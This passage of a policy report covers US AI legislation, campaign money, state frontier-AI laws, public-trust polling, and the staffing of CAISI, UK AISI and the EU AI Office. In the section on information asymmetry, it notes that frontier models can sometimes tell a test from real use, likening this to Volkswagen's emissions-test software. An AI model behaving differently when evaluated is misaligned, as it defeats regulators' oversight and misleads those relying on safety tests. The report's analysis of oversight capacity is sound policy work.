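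The veto also affects what legislators propose. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto favours a light-touch law the president could accept. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework, but that constituents may then feel their concerns have been left out. Legislators can also attach AI provisions to a bill the president badly wants. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. This does not guarantee the president's signature, since Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, although Congress overrode him.

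Disputes over committee jurisdiction are a less visible obstacle. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The Senate has not decided whether to create a new committee either. One bill would give the Commerce Department emergency powers, another would have the Energy Department test models, and a third would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. The choice of department partly determines which committee will oversee the law, so chairs have reasons unrelated to safety to prefer one bill to another.

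Legislators also disagree about what an AI law should do. Some want companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. As a result, a majority may support doing something about AI without agreeing on any particular bill.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework and light regulation, is funded mainly by the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stricter oversight, and its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both say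 the committees are independent of them. Some of the money for stricter rules came from donors whose names are not public (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's totals from federal filings up to 20 October. The last two rows of the table show later figures from NDTV Profit.

| | For lighter, national rules | For stricter rules |
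|---|---|---|
| Primaries, to 20 October | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General elections, to 20 October | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Whole campaign | at least $54 million (Leading the Future) | more than $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, its Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, author of the state's RAISE Act, while Anthropic-backed committees spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%, although his side spent more. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate who lost a seat her party normally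 holds easily.

Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI regulation. Its ads often didn't mention AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) traces that approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which found in 2024 that it did better by talking about issues voters already cared about. Candidates who win with such ads know who paid for them, but they have no public mandate on AI.

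Money probably matters more for stopping bills than for passing them. A donor who wants no law needs the support of only a few committee chairs or 41 senators. But legislators now have some evidence that being close to the industry can lose them votes, and the industry's critics also have money. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

### The states as an alternative

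State legislatures have got further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Wiener's bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller but equally dangerous ones and could give the public a false sense of security.

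The effort survived the veto because Newsom was open to a different bill. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

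New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. That version required companies to publish safety protocols, disclose serious incidents and make sure their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with SB 315.

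Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In its March 2026 framework, the White House again asked Congress for preemption. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the change.

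Supporters of one national rule, including OpenAI, have a reasonable case. A model released in California is available everywhere, so one state's legislature can set rules for people who can't vote there. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would also cost money, and the burden would be heaviest for companies without large legal departments. States have little access to classified information about weapons or foreign intelligence services, and few could test a frontier model themselves.

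But the patchwork of state laws is so far less of a problem for frontier developers than the word suggests. The California and New York laws overlap heavily, and a company that has to report an incident to both states can usually comply by meeting the shorter deadline. The burden would be much heavier if one state required something another prohibited. Anthropic supports the state laws, and Senator Maria Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. If Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on its own standard, it will remove the only American statutes written for frontier models, with only the promise of a federal standard to replace them. The best argument for the state laws is that the states have already acted, and Congress can still replace their laws with a better one.

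### Waiting for a disaster

Some advocates of AI regulation expect Congress to act only after a catastrophe. For them, the wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989 is an encouraging precedent. Congress had argued over oil spill liability since the 1970s, partly about whether a federal law should override state ones. The spill made the issue urgent, and less than 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place and drew mostly on existing ideas.

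Other shocks have led to no new laws, or none for a long time. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to extend background checks got 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60. Ten years later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a narrower gun law in a month. Public horror was intense both times, but the second bill was different and enough Republican senators accepted it.

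Congress can also move too fast. After recalls of toys containing lead in 2007, it passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by huge majorities in 2008. The Act set strict lead limits and required outside laboratories to test children's products. Regulators had to suspend much of the testing in early 2009 because the rules and laboratories were not ready. The limits also applied to metal parts in children's quad bikes, so dealers stopped selling the bikes, and the safety commission worried that children would ride more dangerous adult ones instead. Congress corrected the law in 2011. If Congress passed a law a month after an AI disaster requiring tests of every frontier model, it could easily repeat the mistake. There might be too few testers, and the law might base its definition of a frontier model on whichever one had just caused harm.

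Waiting has further drawbacks for AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 19-fold in the 17 months Congress took to pass the oil law. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases suggest that the public may learn the details weeks or months after an incident, when some of the shock that Birkland thought important has faded. An incident bad enough to win over 11 Republican senators might also do damage that no later law could undo.

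Congress will probably still wait for a disaster before it acts. Legislators can prepare for that by agreeing on a narrow text with a fixed review date while they have time to hear objections. They could also settle now which department would be in charge and what happens to the state laws, since both questions would remain open after a disaster.

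## How public trust limits or enables action

Even if a law on frontier models passed, people might not accept its costs. If officials delayed the Friday release in the Monday case, businesses waiting for the model would lose money immediately, while the public would never see the attack that the delay prevented. Because the full test results would have to stay secret, people would largely have to trust officials that the delay was necessary.

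### Why trust matters

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi compared how people in six democracies responded to conscription, one of the heaviest demands a state can make. She concluded that many citizens give "contingent consent", meaning they comply with a burdensome demand if they think the government keeps its promises and other people are doing their share. In 1942 the Canadian government asked voters to release it from a promise not to conscript men for service overseas. Almost three-quarters of voters in Quebec refused, while most voters in every other province agreed. French-speaking Canadians had opposed conscription in the previous war too, and the government had imposed it anyway.

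Levi's second condition matters a good deal for AI because a developer that holds back a model loses customers to any competitor that doesn't. The developer therefore has little reason to cooperate unless it believes officials will treat its competitors the same way.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Those who felt that neutral, respectful officials had given them a fair hearing were more willing to accept a decision that went against them. Belief in the authorities' legitimacy predicted obedience better than fear of punishment did.

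Interviews cannot fully show whether fair treatment builds trust, because people who already trust the police may remember their treatment as fairer. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used many experiments to test the effect of fair procedures in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). Fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. A developer that loses a profitable release is therefore unlikely to be satisfied just because the agency gave it a fair hearing.

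Trust also affects what officials find out. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report near misses. Pilots worried that the agency, which could suspend their licences, would use the reports against them, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the scheme the following year. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Engineers who notice an AI agent behaving dangerously may have similar worries about a regulator or their own employer. There is also some evidence that it helps when regulators trust the people they regulate. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that Australian nursing homes tended to improve their compliance when managers felt that inspectors trusted them.

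A distrusted policy is also less likely to survive a mistake. In 2014, England's health service planned to copy patients' records from their family doctors into a central database called care.data. Parliament had already provided the legal power. But the health service explained the scheme badly, and newspapers reported that it had earlier supplied hospital records to a body representing actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. More than a million people opted out. The health service paused the scheme within weeks, and the government abandoned it in 2016. An AI testing agency that wrongly delayed a harmless model could lose its powers in a similar way, especially if few people understood why it had them.

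Raising public trust is not enough by itself, because an advertising campaign could improve an agency's poll ratings without improving its tests. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, which an institution has or lacks. People do well to trust honest and competent institutions and to distrust the others. O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information helps by itself, because people need to be able to question and check it.

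### Whom people trust with AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted particular governments to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The share who trusted their own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not.

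The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the study. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 70% of respondents said that AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. On average, they had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments or technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest.

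Americans' trust in the federal government to regulate AI differs by party. In *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January poll of 1,005 registered voters commissioned by Fox News, 63% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. That figure has barely changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The most confident groups in January were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, at 57%, and Republican men, at 55%. Pew's 2025 survey found a similar difference, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI.

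Pew has asked Americans for decades whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right most of the time. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who did fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans, probably because the presidency changed parties. Overall trust fell by only about five points. If an AI agency answers closely to the president, about half the country may start to distrust it each time the presidency changes parties, even if its staff and methods stay the same.

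Americans trust companies on AI about as little as they trust the government. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The results were harsher in a late 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, paid for by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that was campaigning for states' right to regulate AI. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

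Industry does less badly, however, when pollsters ask who should be in charge. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry came first only because the question divided government into three options, which together had 61%.

In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Fewer wanted the government to do it, and fewer still wanted the companies to. Confidence in scientists varies by party, however, with 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans telling Pew in 2024 that they had at least a fair amount. Respondents to the Gallup poll also may not have considered that many of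 the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or taken its money.

### Wanting rules from a distrusted government

Large majorities still want the government to regulate AI. In the same Gallup poll, 80% wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of survey respondents favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation.

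Polls from campaigners give similar results. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from September 2024 in which 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, including 66% of Trump's supporters. Of the 40 industries YouGov asked about, AI had the most support for more regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, ran a poll for the news site Transformer in early 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported mandatory safety measures together with approval from a government board before release, which amounts to licensing. But the question combined the measures with the board, so some respondents may have wanted the safety standards without thinking much about who would enforce them.

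Many people must want the government to keep its AI rules while doubting its ability to regulate AI. If Gallup's 80% and Fox's 63% described the same population, at least 43% would hold both views (80 + 63 − 100). The two samples differ, so this is a rough calculation, but it makes it hard to explain the contradiction as the views of two separate groups.

*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues, found that people in countries with little trust want more regulation, even where they know the government to be corrupt. They argue that people who expect businesses to cheat prefer bad regulation to none. Pew's 2024 survey fits this pattern well, with 58% of Americans more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI and 21% more concerned that it would go too far. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation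 by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, reported that 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan for AI displacing whole industries.

So low confidence in the government often means people expect it to do too little, but not always. Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). People who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some systems, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Distrust of companies therefore raises demand for rules, while distrust of government lowers it somewhat. Most Americans distrust both, and their distrust of companies currently seems to affect their poll answers more.

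### How firm these opinions are

Two polls found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

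Support for a specific slowdown varies much more with the wording. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, reported in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), asked whether people preferred to slow AI down or speed it up. In *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), the polling company Verasight gave respondents an argument for each side before asking. The Axios Harris poll, reported in *Americans to business* (2025), used less neutral wording, contrasting getting AI right with making mistakes.

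Other polls asked about a pause. In the question reported in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed one. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders's bill in September 2026, and Common Dreams published the results. The table also includes the CNBC survey for comparison.

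| Poll | What it asked about | Slower, or a pause | Faster, or no pause | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slowing down or speeding up | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Verasight, 2024 | Slowing down for safety, or speeding up for better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slow and right first time, or fast with mistakes | 77% | 23% | – |
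| Verasight, 2025 | A pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until there are stronger rules | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | A pause until a new regulator exists, and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| CNBC, 2026 | A pause until Congress passes rules | 52% | 32% | 16% |

Support for slowing down AI led by 64 points when the question left out AI's benefits and by 23 points six months later when a question included them. These polls had different samples and dates, so the wording cannot account for every difference. More people favored caution in every poll, but an industry campaign that keeps reminding people of the benefits they might lose could probably shrink that majority considerably.

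Competition with China is the reason American politicians most often give for not slowing down. When Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten wanted careful development and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, although Republicans cared about it more than Democrats. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September YouGov survey for the network of 2,051 adults, who didn't have to choose between the two goals. Most wanted development to slow down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a president could claim public support for either policy.

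None of these questions included a price, which can greatly affect support. In a 2018 survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. Slowing AI down could also deprive people of a tool they use. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). People who want regulation in general may well object when an official withdraws a model they enjoy using.

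Polls before the midterms showed that most voters care more about other issues than about AI. Feelings about AI seem to be getting stronger, though. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger can make people vote, but legislators can't tell from it which bill those people want.

In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi gave randomly chosen groups different texts to isolate the effect of wording (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Legislators can therefore talk about extreme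 risks without making voters less worried about immediate ones. But the experiments measured worry, and worried people may still refuse to pay for a policy.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people respond to political language, thinks some advocates of regulation are weakening their own case. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, published in The Contrarian, it criticises senators who complain that Congress moves like a "glacier" compared with AI. People who hear that nobody can keep up with the technology may conclude that regulation is pointless. An experiment could test this by giving one group the senators' remarks, telling another that companies build and run AI models, and asking both about the same bill.

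### What governments should do about distrust

Polls give opponents of a powerful AI regulator a real argument. Most voters have doubted the federal government's competence on AI under presidents of both parties, so electing a different president is unlikely to solve the problem. If O'Neill is right that people should trust only trustworthy institutions, a government that cannot test models well does not deserve more trust. Giving it licensing power would not make it more competent, and every later president would inherit that power. By Levi's account, people are less willing to comply when they think an official is acting for partisan reasons, and developers would know that the public would sympathize with them if they resisted.

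But the same polls give little support to leaving matters with the companies, which Americans distrust about as much. They also don't show that most people would object to the government having the power, since 58% feared that it would do too little and only 21% that it would do too much. A better inference is that people want somebody to control AI but don't much like any of the available options.

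The alternative is to give the work to bodies with some independence from the president and industry, and to require them to show how they reach their decisions. Gallup's figures on expert testing and the Melbourne study's finding of confidence in universities directly support this. The pilots' reporting scheme is stronger evidence on one point, because pilots had to act on their trust by sending in reports, while nobody in these polls has yet had to accept an expert board's decision to delay a model. Public confidence in such a board might fall quickly after its first unpopular decision.

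Tyler's work gives governments reasons to hear developers and explain decisions, though Esaiasson's experiments suggest that good procedure will win over only some of the people who lose from a decision. Secrecy makes even that harder. The United States, for example, has not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats competitors alike. Tyler's and Esaiasson's findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the public would not lose from a decision about one company's model. They would mainly need some reason to think that the officials were competent and had not favoured a rival.

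An agency can start giving people a reason to trust it before an emergency. It could publish its methods and regular summaries of its reviews, including the models it cleared and the mistakes it made. It could also let outside researchers check a sample of the reviews. When it later asked for a delay based on evidence it had to keep secret, people would at least know how often it had been right. To build this record, the agency would need several years of routine reviews and enough competent testers to carry them out.

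## Whether public agencies have the staff, money and information

Building that record takes expertise, money, computing power, access to models, a legal mandate and independence. Testers without the right expertise may run standard hacking tests on the Monday model and miss the harm it could do to a power grid. An agency without money loses the experts it has. An agency with little computing power can try each attack only a few times. If an attack works one time in a hundred, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99^10), while 300 attempts have about a 95% chance. If the developer refuses access until Friday, the testers start work on the same day as the attackers.

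An agency that finds a flaw may be unable to make anybody fix it without a legal mandate, and may have to keep quiet about it if the agency isn't independent. Good scientists and enough money don't guarantee success either. The US Centers for Disease Control had both, but its first COVID-19 test was faulty.

### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that the Trump administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, is strongest in expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calls its technical staff some of the best in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

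Congress gave CAISI only $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts the UK budget at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's money this year to about $15 million. If each employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

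A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the agency will need closer to $100 million, and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment for that amount. According to FedScoop, he said he withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Sources told Transformer that the reason was a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

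CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, and they had still not resumed by November.

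CAISI depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). No law requires the companies, or anyone in government, to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI appears to have tested one of the two Anthropic models days before the government's June order against them, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

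In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

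Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official gave a narrower reason, poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The June order gives this view some support, since good tests are of little use if nobody consults them. In Britain, Jade Leung, one of UK AISI's leaders, has served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer, such links help the institute influence policy.

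But UK AISI still publishes its research. CAISI stopped communicating publicly before its staff began reporting to the White House, so the critics' worry has some basis. A reasonable compromise would be to let CAISI brief the president directly and require it by law to publish a summary of each review by a fixed date. Officials could remove dangerous details, but they could not easily hide that a review took place or what it concluded.

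### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In July, its parent ministry, DSIT (2026), reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In the October Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this money covers, so its effect on the annual budget is unclear. The Budget also provided £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*).

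The British government pays these specialists outside its normal scale for digital staff. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advertisement, lists pay bands from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top, £68,770 is base salary and £76,230 is a "technical talent allowance". Some posts also need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level, so UK AISI cannot quickly fill them from abroad.

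UK AISI's results look good, although the evidence is thin. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for new models this year listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by its US counterpart, CAISI. But the developers chose what to list, and CAISI may have reported flaws to them privately.

UK AISI has no power to compel anyone. It gets access to models before release because developers agree to provide it. Most of these developers are American companies, and they could stop, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with them.

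The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in nearly the opposite position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

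The unit that evaluates models in the EU's AI Office had just 36 staff days before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official put the whole office at about 145 people. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report by Dagens PS, says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people and that the EU's rigid pay scales are slowing recruitment. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, which is slow for a field where models change within months (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

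The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Sending these questions takes much less effort than checking the answers. By October the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

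### What seven models a month would require

Developers announced or released at least seven notable models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day window. If an agency reviewed each model for that long, and seven models kept arriving every 30 days, it would have an average of seven reviews under way at once.

UK AISI's record allows a rough estimate of how many testers this would take. It tested about 30 models in the roughly 29 months from its founding in November 2023 to the end of March 2026. Its technical staff grew to more than 100 in that time, so this estimate assumes an average of 60. If they spent half their time testing particular models and the rest on research and tools, each model took 60 × 29 × 0.5 / 30, or 29 months of one person's work. If they spent only a quarter of their time on testing, each model took about 14.5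 months.

Some of September's models were smaller or updated versions of existing ones and might not need a complete review. The last column of the table assumes that four of the seven needed only a quarter of the usual work.

| UK AISI staff time assumed to go on testing | Testers needed for seven full reviews a month | Testers needed for three full and four short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 203 | 116 |
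| A quarter | about 102 | 58 |

Transformer's comparison of staff numbers suggests that CAISI has roughly 30 technical people, who could finish one or two full model reviews a month if they did nothing else. At $300,000 a person, the 58 testers needed in the easiest case would cost about $17 million a year, most of the $20 million in the House bill. The 203 testers needed in the hardest case would cost about $61 million a year. Obernolte's $100 million would cover the larger team and leave some money for secure computers.

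These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. UK AISI may have tested some models much more narrowly than a full review would require. But testers can reuse a good test on the next model, so the work per model should fall as an agency gains experience. September may have been unusually busy, but an agency has to cope with busy months. Work that would take one person 29 months may also take 29 people more than a month, because some tests have to wait for the results of others.

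In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) argues that the workload is light enough for government to test models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. She accepts that the workload could grow as model versions multiply, and judging by September, it seems to have done so already. She adds that running finished models is fairly cheap compared with training them, so the scarce resources are experts and computers secure enough for classified work.

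Khan's paper examines a law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that the review would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. With 30 testers and seven full reviews to do, CAISI would not have finished reviewing at least five of September's models before they came out. Developers might even gain by releasing models in busy months.

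Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines were more likely to cause safety problems later, although the agency disputed some of the data.

Khan suggests giving an agency a short extension when it runs out of time. This would help with one difficult model, but not with a permanent shortage of testers. If seven models arrive each month and the agency can review two, the queue grows by five a month, and every extension makes later developers wait longer. The agency would have to decide which models most needed a full review, using a quick first test and the developer's account of what had changed. Even with more staff, it would have to invent some of its tests as the deadline approached, because Khan notes that there is no agreed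 way to measure whether people could lose control of a model.

### Learning from the companies it oversees

A developer knows more about its model than a public agency does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what the model does inside the company. The agency sees a version that the developer supplies, often for a limited time. In the Medicare case, the model was running inside OpenAI, so a review of public releases would not have covered it.

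Independent measurement can reveal what a company has not disclosed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on the road and found far higher emissions. Frontier models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so even an honest developer may give an agency misleading information.

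The EU AI Office can get information without the companies' cooperation. Engineers and contractors can report problems anonymously through a secure inbox, where officials can ask them follow-up questions (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). Such reports could help a small team decide where to look. But the inbox works only if people inside the companies trust it, and investigators still need enough expertise to tell a serious warning from an ordinary workplace dispute.

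An agency that depends on companies for information may come to share their views. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery if officials hear the industry's arguments every day and rarely hear anyone else's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want because each company has far more at stake than any member of the public.

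For AI, Khan sees the greatest danger in the design of tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, using data they supply, to design ways of measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. Whoever designs those measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs developers' help because they have much of the expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers check them and leaving the final decision to CAISI.

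Staff also move between the agencies and the companies. UK AISI's leaders include people who once worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its testers could earn far more at a developer. Evidence on whether this weakens regulation is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who left for private law firms had generally been tougher on companies, perhaps to show off their skill. AI testers who hope to work for a developer could likewise have a reason to find serious flaws or to overlook them.

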